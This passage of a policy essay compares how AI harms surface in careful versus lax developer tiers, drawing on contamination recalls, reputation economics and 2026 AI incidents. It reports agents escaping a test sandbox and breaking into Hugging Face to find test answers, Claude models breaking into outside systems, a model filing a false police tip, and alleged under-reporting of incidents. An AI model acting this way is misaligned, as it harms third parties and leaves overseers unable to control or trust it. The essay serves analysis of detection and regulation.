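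The prediction changes if victims notice the harm themselves. A hospital knows it has been attacked when ransomware locks its files, whichever model the criminal used. If people noticed and reported harm from both tiers at the high tier's rates, the low tier would produce 40 reports and the high tier 32, and the first report would involve a low-tier model 56% of the time. But the public would still need to know which model was involved. If investigators could identify it in only a quarter of the low tier's cases, 10 of the 40 reports would name a low-tier model.

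### Melamine, heparin and valsartan

Contaminated goods sold in both strict and lax markets allow a rough check. Melamine is an industrial chemical that makes diluted food appear richer in protein on standard tests. In early 2007 it reached North American pets in wheat gluten from China. The pet food manufacturer Menu Foods received its first complaints about sick animals on 20 February, ran feeding trials in which some animals died, and recalled 60 million cans and pouches on 16 March. Laboratories found the melamine by the end of March.

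Dogs in Asia had been eating melamine years before the American pet food recall. Thousands developed kidney failure in 2004 after eating pet food made in Thailand, and investigators blamed mould. Cathy Brown of the University of Georgia and colleagues compared tissue from the Asian and American outbreaks only after the recall, and found melamine in both.

Melamine next poisoned babies in China. The dairy company Sanlu began to receive complaints about its infant formula in December 2007, and its own tests had found melamine by 1 August 2008, a week before the Beijing Olympics. Fonterra, the New Zealand company that owned part of Sanlu, pressed for a public recall without success, and New Zealand's government raised the matter with Beijing in early September. A Shanghai newspaper named Sanlu on 11 September. About 300,000 babies fell ill and at least six died. Parents and doctors had noticed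 the illness, but the public warning came nine months after the first complaints, compared with 24 days for the pet food.

With heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, the delay was in connecting cases. In January 2008 an American children's hospital reported sudden reactions in dialysis patients, and the CDC asked kidney specialists across the country whether they had seen others. One dialysis supplier replied on 9 January that it had heard of about 50 in the previous two weeks, according to the CDC's *Acute Allergic-Type Reactions Among Patients Undergoing Hemodialysis*. Another had known of reactions since 10 December. NEJM Clinician reports 152 reactions in 113 patients across 13 states. Dialysis patients reacted an average of five minutes after receiving the drug, which made the cause fairly easy to guess.

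In March the FDA (2008) announced that it had identified the contaminant and found it in ingredients from a plant in Changzhou, China. The contaminant cost about a hundredth as much to make as heparin and passed the standard tests, according to Pew's *Heparin*, which lists recalls in eight other countries, including Germany and Japan.

Harm of this kind can go unnoticed even in a strict market. *Finding Potential Adverse Events in the Unstructured Text*, a study of hospital records, found that sudden drops in blood pressure after heparin began to increase before 2006, but staff had not linked them to the drug. The drops became less common when the recalls began, which suggests contamination but doesn't prove it.

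A low number of reports can sometimes mean little harm rather than poor detection. Few reports came from Brazil, where hospitals also used contaminated heparin. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* describes contaminated stock at the researchers' own hospital, where they saw no reactions in patients, and laboratory tests showing that this version of the contaminant lacked the usual effect.

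Only laboratory testing could reveal the problem with valsartan, a blood pressure drug. In June 2018 a customer of the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai complained about an unexplained reading in a routine chemical test. The cause was NDMA, a probable carcinogen, which had probably been forming since Huahai changed its process about six years earlier. European regulators announced a recall in July, and more than 20 countries were soon involved. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose every day for four years, there would be one extra case of cancer among them, which no doctor could have distinguished from the ordinary cases.

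Buyers, hospitals or laboratories serving strict markets identified the pet food, heparin and valsartan problems. The infant formula problem was discovered in China because the formula was sold mainly there, and the toxic cough syrup was likewise discovered in Gambia. These are famous cases, though, and the list can't include contamination that nobody noticed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some safeguards turned off. Agents running on these models, mainly an unreleased research model, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. METR found that about 700 agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

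The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What people knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, but the people in charge didn't know how much the agents had been communicating |
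| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face published an account without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker had used a closed model with its refusals bypassed or an open-weight model without refusals. OpenAI's records showed which it was. If someone had run a downloaded model on rented computers, Hugging Face would probably have noticed the attack just as quickly, but no developer would have had records to match against it.

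OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But the alert came three days after Hugging Face's public account, so it is hard to know how soon OpenAI would have made the connection without that account. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* raises a similar doubt.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried using closed models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack code they needed to submit. They then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Low-tier models can therefore make incidents easier to detect and understand, including those caused by high-tier models.

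This incident fits the expectation that harms requiring the most capability appear at the frontier first. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If open models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, an open-weight model should be able to do something comparable in early 2027 at the soonest. It will probably take longer, because that lag is measured against released models and the main model in this incident was unreleased.

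Careful testing also made the accident possible, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do at their most capable. A developer that never ran such a test would avoid this accident, but it might learn about the same ability from its customers.

### What Anthropic found in its logs

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Within a day, Anthropic had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic could reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

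The search still missed a break-in from January 2026. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic found it in August, in another batch of records it came across while preparing material for METR. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. So even a company that kept detailed logs took at least seven months to find its earliest known case, and found it partly because an outside evaluator had asked for material.

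The three incidents in the July review involved six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Suppose 1,000 companies had each made the same mistake in 141 runs of a downloaded model. At least 994 of them would have had no incident. Each of the other six or fewer would have had to find the incident in its own records, and nobody could have seen the pattern. This is probably the biggest difference between the tiers in how harm comes to light.

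In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a group of less serious cases, in which models exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms on real websites and worked around limits on access to data. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal effect in the real world. In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam, and the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them 81 days later.

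Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small models, and filling in a form doesn't take frontier ability. Many open-weight models could make the same mistake, and some probably have. The Hugging Face break-in came from the high tier largely because of what its models could do, but the false tip was discovered there because Anthropic kept records and searched them.

### Harms that need only weak safeguards

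People have a reason to start with the low tier when they want something that most careful developers' models refuse to provide. Sexual images of children are the clearest example. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, warned in 2023 that offenders could download image models and use them offline, where no company could detect it. The charity learned of the harm by finding the images, and often could not identify the model that made them.

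Closed models can also cause this kind of harm. In January 2026 there was an international outcry after weak safeguards let users of xAI's Grok, a closed model, make sexual images of real people, including children. The images came to light quickly because Grok posted many of them publicly on the social network X.

Malware falls between these cases, because it can leave evidence on the victim's computer. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described a program that attackers had used against government offices. It relied on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model to write its commands. Investigators could identify the model because the program reached it through Hugging Face's servers. If the attackers had run Qwen on their own machines and sent only the finished commands, investigators might never have discovered the model's role.

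Users are unlikely to notice some flaws, as with the impurity in valsartan. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write insecure code when a request mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China. A programmer using the model would have seen only ordinary-looking code. Because the weights were public, CrowdStrike could run the model on its own computers and repeat the test thousands of times. Open weights can therefore increase the share of hidden flaws that someone notices.

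### What incident records leave out

Public databases mostly collect incidents that journalists have covered. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in news coverage. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers the break-ins that Anthropic found in its own logs. It has an AI-written summary and a warning that the information doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The incident became news because Anthropic announced it, so a company that searched less and published nothing would have had a cleaner record. The volunteer-run AI Incident Database also relies mainly on press reports, which favour well-known products and unusual stories.

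Company reports on misuse draw on private logs, so they include cases that no journalist could find, but they cover only the company's own models. No developer can write such a report about downloaded copies of its model. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it described a campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024. These totals depend on how hard each company looked and what it chose to publish.

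Security companies can make the opposite mistake and report a threat that has harmed nobody. In August 2025 ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. The ransomware was a prototype built by researchers at New York University. A database that counted it as an attack would have overstated the harm done by low-assurance models.

Independent evaluators can reduce some of these biases. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. But METR's work adds mostly to the high tier's count, since it depends on companies that have records and will share them.

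Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents would give a better idea of how many are missing from both. Suppose victims report 40 scams that used a certain open-weight model, and the logs of the companies that host it contain 50, including 20 that victims also reported. Victims therefore reported 40% of the scams in the logs. If they reported other scams at the same rate, there were about 100 in total, 30 of which are on neither list. This estimate would be too low if hosts tend to catch the same scams that victims notice, and the logs would not cover scammers who run the model at home.

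### Who has to report

Laws can increase the share of incidents that developers report, but they do less to increase the share that anyone notices.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
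| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for first reports under the code of practice, depending on the harm |

None of the three exempts a developer above its threshold because it publishes a model's weights. The thresholds leave out smaller developers and companies that only download and use a model. A large open-weight developer must report the serious incidents it learns about, but it may first read about them in the news. California partly makes up for this by letting members of the public report incidents to its Office of Emergency Services.

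The definitions also leave out most of what developers disclosed in 2026. California's definition covers catastrophic harm and certain events that kill or injure someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether California's law required a report probably depends on how one reads the deception clause. The false tip to the Philadelphia police falls well outside California's definition. The EU's definition is broader and includes serious harm to property, health and fundamental rights, but a form that ended up in a spam folder would almost certainly not qualify either.

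Most public evidence about near misses therefore comes from voluntary disclosures by a few companies in the high tier. The state laws will add to this imbalance at first, because they apply to the developers most likely to have logs. A rise in official reports from 2027, when New York's law takes effect, would not by itself mean that frontier models had become more dangerous.

### Which tier should come first

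Harm from bad advice to ordinary users will probably surface first in the high tier, mainly because its chatbots have the most users and their conversations are often saved. In August 2025, for example, the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI after finding his ChatGPT conversations on his phone.

With biological weapons, failed attempts and completed attacks may surface in different tiers. The developer of a closed model can flag a suspicious conversation and report it before anyone is hurt. Someone who uses a downloaded model leaves no such warning, so the first sign might be an illness or an arrest. The first reported attempts will therefore probably involve closed models. An actual attack is more likely to involve an open-weight model once those models are capable enough, though this is the least certain forecast here.

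| Type of harm | First reports should come from | What would count against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that break into well-defended systems on their own | High tier | The first case of a new kind involves an open-weight model, although closed models had the same ability months earlier |
| Minor unintended actions, such as false forms | High tier, because of its logs | Companies hosting open-weight models search their logs equally thoroughly and find almost nothing |
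| Large hacking campaigns | High tier | Attackers' seized computers show that earlier campaigns of the same kind used downloaded models and that victims had already reported them |
| Sexual images, fraud and simple malware | Low tier, often without a named model | Investigators trace most early cases of a new kind to well-guarded closed models |
| Attempts to get help with biological weapons | High tier | Police find the first attempts on computers running downloaded models, while closed developers find none in their logs |
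| Bad advice to ordinary users | High tier, because of its many users | Complaints appear first among users of little-known models |
| Hidden flaws in a model | Low tier, where the weights are open | Developers or auditors find new kinds of flaw in closed models before outsiders find them in open ones |

Counting incidents isn't enough to test most of these forecasts, because the high tier could have more reports due to greater capability, more users or better records. The best test would compare open-weight and closed models of similar ability, all widely used through hosting companies, by searching their logs in the same way. If the open-weight models showed as many unintended actions per million tasks as the closed ones, the high tier's longer public record would mostly reflect better detection.

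## What an incident in one tier does to the other

When an AI incident becomes public, people may blame one company, its whole tier or AI in general. If they blame only the company, its rivals can gain customers. If they blame everyone, careful developers suffer for the mistakes of careless ones, and have a reason either to improve the whole industry or to prove that they are different from the careless developers. A bad enough incident may also change the law for all developers.

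### One seller's failure, everyone's loss

Buyers who know little about a seller's record judge the seller partly by the reputation of its group. Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) models this with sellers who are always honest, sellers who always cheat, and opportunists who stay honest only if a good record is profitable. Buyers sometimes learn that a seller has cheated, but often they don't.

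Suppose a buyer gains 10 by giving an important job to an honest seller and nothing by giving it to a cheat. A minor job is worth 6 with an honest seller and 4 with a cheat. The buyer should then offer the important job only if the seller is more than 50% likely to be honest. Of 100 sellers, 40 are always honest, 20 always cheat and 40 are opportunists, and buyers detect a quarter of the cheats. While the opportunists behave, 80 sellers who are acting honestly and 15 undetected cheats have clean records, so a seller with a clean record is 84% likely to be honest. If the opportunists start cheating, 40 honest sellers and 45 undetected cheats have clean records, and the likelihood drops to 47%. Buyers then stop offering important jobs to any seller, including the 40 who are always honest.

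A clean record then brings no reward, so the opportunists have no reason to reform, and buyers are just as suspicious of newcomers. In Tirole's 1993 draft, one bad period can make buyers distrust sellers permanently, and a short crackdown doesn't restore trust. Better information can help. If buyers learned of half of the cheats instead of a quarter, a seller with a clean record would be 57% likely to be honest, and buyers would offer important jobs again.

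China's 2008 melamine scandal allowed economists to measure such losses. Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, combined export records with official inspection reports to distinguish dairy exporters whose products contained melamine from those that inspectors had cleared and those that nobody had inspected. After the scandal, the contaminated firms' export revenue fell by 84% relative to the national trend. The effect on the other firms was 64% as large, which implies a fall of roughly 54%.

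The firms that inspectors had cleared did no better than the uninspected ones, though the estimates for cleared firms are imprecise. Foreign buyers may not have known which firms had been cleared, because foreign newspapers, unlike Chinese ones, usually didn't print the full list of contaminated firms. Bai and colleagues also found smaller losses in countries where people were better informed about the scandal, as Tirole's theory would predict. New exporters suffered more than established ones.

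Foreign brands gained from the same scandal, because Chinese parents could easily tell them apart from local ones. Parents bought so much foreign formula that in 2013 Hong Kong limited departing travellers to two tins each.

The American toy industry had a similar experience in 2007, when regulators recalled more than 200 toys and other children's products. Most of the toys were recalled because of lead, and almost all of them came from China. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) examines how the recalls affected sales. In the 2009 version, manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25% fewer infant and preschool toys that Christmas than two years earlier. A weakening economy might explain some of the drop, but book sales were flat and video game sales rose. Manufacturers with recalls lost sales of toys similar to the recalled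 ones, but not of their other toys. Shoppers seem to have worried more about production methods that manufacturers shared than about particular companies.

A failure also sends some customers to competitors, which can offset the suspicion. After Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had cheated on emissions tests, other German carmakers gained some of its American customers. But Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues estimate in *Firms and Collective Reputation* that those carmakers lost about 105,000 sales overall, worth $5.2 billion.

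The size of each tier affects this balance. Suppose careful AI developers have 80 customers and careless ones have 20, and eight of the 20 switch to careful developers after a careless developer's failure. The careful developers lose business overall if more than eight of their own customers, or one in ten, give up on AI. When the low tier is small, few customers can switch from it, so even mild suspicion can leave the high tier worse off.

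### Raising the whole industry

Chemical companies faced this problem after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between companies, so a firm could do little on its own to restore its reputation. In 1989 the main American trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its codes contained more than 100 practices for purposes such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. But companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association expelled no company for falling short.

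King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and products and for the toxicity of each chemical. Members of the self-regulation program polluted more than similar companies to begin with, and they did not improve faster. In some tests they improved more slowly, though this difference faded after controlling for lasting differences between companies. King and Lenox warn that membership can act as a "smoke screen" because it makes good and bad performers look alike.

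The industry as a whole cut its emissions by nearly half, and companies outside Responsible Care sped up their cuts after the programme began. The programme may have drawn attention to them, which would be an odd kind of spread, since outsiders improved more than members. But the government had also begun publishing each plant's emissions in the late 1980s, which put pressure on all the companies.

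Later research found worse results for pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for the kind of company that joins, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. The results for accidents are better, with estimates of between 0.7 and 3 fewer a year per 100 member plants. Companies may have worked hardest on the practices that protected themselves, since an explosion wrecks their own plant while much of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours.

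King and Lenox thought the programme lacked penalties and outside checks. They contrasted it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A government regulator backed that institute. The institute twice gave its own assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

The chemical industry then added outside certification, which became compulsory for members from 2005, and a system for disciplining companies. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that he thought the reforms were helping. However, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party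 certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents. One likely reason is that the original codes required procedures but set no limits on emissions, so a plant could follow them all and pollute as much as before.

AI safety frameworks have the same weakness. Most describe a process, and few specify how much risk is too much. The chemical industry's experience suggests that the audits under the White House accord could change little if they check only whether a company followed its own procedures.

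### Proving that one firm is different

A careful developer can instead get a certificate to set itself apart, but this helps little if careless developers can get one too. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and 95% of those would pass an audit. If 10% of careless developers would also pass, a buyer can be 90% sure that a certified developer is careful. If 60% would pass, the buyer can be only 61% sure, not much better than the 50% without an audit.

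Careless or dishonest firms pass audits when auditors check the wrong things. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the implants carried the CE mark. The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, reviewed the company's paperwork and quality system and announced its visits in advance, which gave the company time to hide the silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received implants. The EU has since required certifiers to make unannounced visits. An AI developer could similarly deceive an auditor by showing it a different model from the one in use, and auditors check for that only at AAL-2 and above.

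A certificate can also remove the checks that would show it was undeserved. China used to exempt food producers it judged to be high-quality from routine government inspection, and the formula maker Sanlu was exempt. China ended these exemptions in September 2008, the month tests found melamine in milk from three more leading companies, according to Dairy Foods' *Chinese milk scandal broadens* (2008).

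If one certified firm causes a disaster, buyers will also doubt the other firms' certificates, which will then lose much of their value. Certified firms therefore have a reason to want strict audits, but only while their customers care about certification.

### When disaster raises the floor

Governments sometimes respond to a disaster by imposing a standard on everyone. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. It had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol without testing whether the mixture was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. Federal law did not require safety tests, and the FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

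In June 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The law covered every manufacturer, including those whose sulfanilamide tablets had not poisoned anyone.

The deaths led to the law partly because Congress could work from a stalled bill that reformers had introduced in 1933. The cause of the deaths was also certain, and anyone could see what the old law had failed to require. In 1962, news of the birth defects thalidomide had caused abroad revived another stalled bill, even though the FDA had kept the drug off the American market. The resulting law is best known for requiring proof that drugs work, which had little to do with thalidomide's dangers. A disaster may decide when a law passes, but the law's contents depend on what reformers have already proposed.

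The 2007 toy recalls led to a broad 2008 law that lowered the limits on lead and required outside laboratories to test children's products. Many small toymakers said they couldn't afford the tests, and in 2011 Congress made some allowances for them. Other disasters led only to narrow fixes, such as India's requirement to test cough syrup before export.

A disaster can even be followed by a looser law. In 1989 contaminated L-tryptophan, a dietary supplement, made more than 1,500 Americans ill and killed at least 37. The FDA restricted its sale and proposed tighter rules for all supplements. Manufacturers and health food shops organised a huge letter-writing campaign by customers who feared losing their vitamins. In 1994 Congress passed a law that lets companies sell most supplements without first proving that they are safe. Supplements were a low-assurance tier next to medicines, and that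 tier survived partly because it had many satisfied users. Open-weight AI models also have many satisfied users, and they have Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to lobby for them.

### Grok's images

The outcry over Grok began in late December 2025, when users of X started asking it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children. The case is a fair test of how one careless company affects the rest, because Grok's safeguards against such images were weaker than those of its main competitors. xAI is not a typical low-tier developer, though, since Grok is a closed model and the company has a safety framework.

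Regulators moved quickly in January 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one on 14 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. xAI first limited image-making on X to paying users, then said it had stopped Grok from showing real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters still got Grok to make such images in tests published in early February.

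The law changed too, mostly where a proposal was ready. Parliament had already passed a law making it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent, and the British government brought it into force in February. EU negotiators were already discussing the AI Omnibus, and they added a ban on AI systems that make such images. The US Senate passed a bill to let victims sue, but the House of Representatives also had to approve it.

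These fixes are narrow because they prohibit one kind of output and don't require developers to test for other dangers. But they apply beyond xAI. The EU's ban covers any company that offers such a system in Europe, even if the system is built on an open-weight model. The ban is much harder to enforce against someone who runs a model at home.

There is little sign that xAI's competitors lost customers over Grok, or that they gained many. The analytics firm Apptopia put Grok's share of the American chatbot market at about 18% in January, up from 14% in December. The Defense Department announced that same month that it would bring Grok onto its networks. Buyers could see that Grok was responsible, which probably protected xAI's competitors, but many buyers evidently didn't mind.

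There is just as little evidence that other developers tightened their safeguards in response. OpenAI postponed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT in March 2026, but attributed the delay to more urgent work. Companies that already blocked such images had less to change, so Grok's failure may have confirmed their existing practice without leading them to improve it.

### Lawsuits over the 2026 break-ins

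The failures at frontier companies that summer led to legal action against developers in the high tier. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers harm to rights the community shares. It alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

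California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and take away any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two would together owe $400,000, but it could also count misleading statements separately and reach a far larger sum. Even so, an order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

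OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His reply has some basis, since Anthropic found similar break-ins in its own records. But it also encourages people to see the failure as the industry's, which can damage the reputation the labs share. If every lab does have this problem, that is an argument for a rule that covers them all.

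The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has subpoenaed more than one AI company over safety incidents. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the inquiry had begun that summer and also covered safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

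Both the suit and the inquiry use general laws that long predate these models. The conditions that produced the 1938 drug law are only partly present. Proposals for mandatory testing are ready, including Amodei's, but the break-ins killed nobody, and the public can't easily picture the harm. A narrow rule about isolating models during tests therefore seems more likely than a general requirement to prove that a model is safe before release.

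The legal response could also weaken assurance in the high tier. California's case draws on what OpenAI told investigators and on research it published on its own models' misbehaviour. A developer that keeps no logs and publishes nothing supplies much less evidence against itself. Deception claims are also harder to bring against a company that promises little, because they compare a company's conduct with its promises. But California also alleges that OpenAI disclosed too few incidents. If the state wins on that point, companies that have already made safety claims will have a reason to disclose more.

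The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a developer's promises, so it could apply to a developer that has never published a safety framework. If the court accepts the claim, California could use the same argument against a company that carelessly releases an open-weight model, provided the company has money or staff within reach of an American court.
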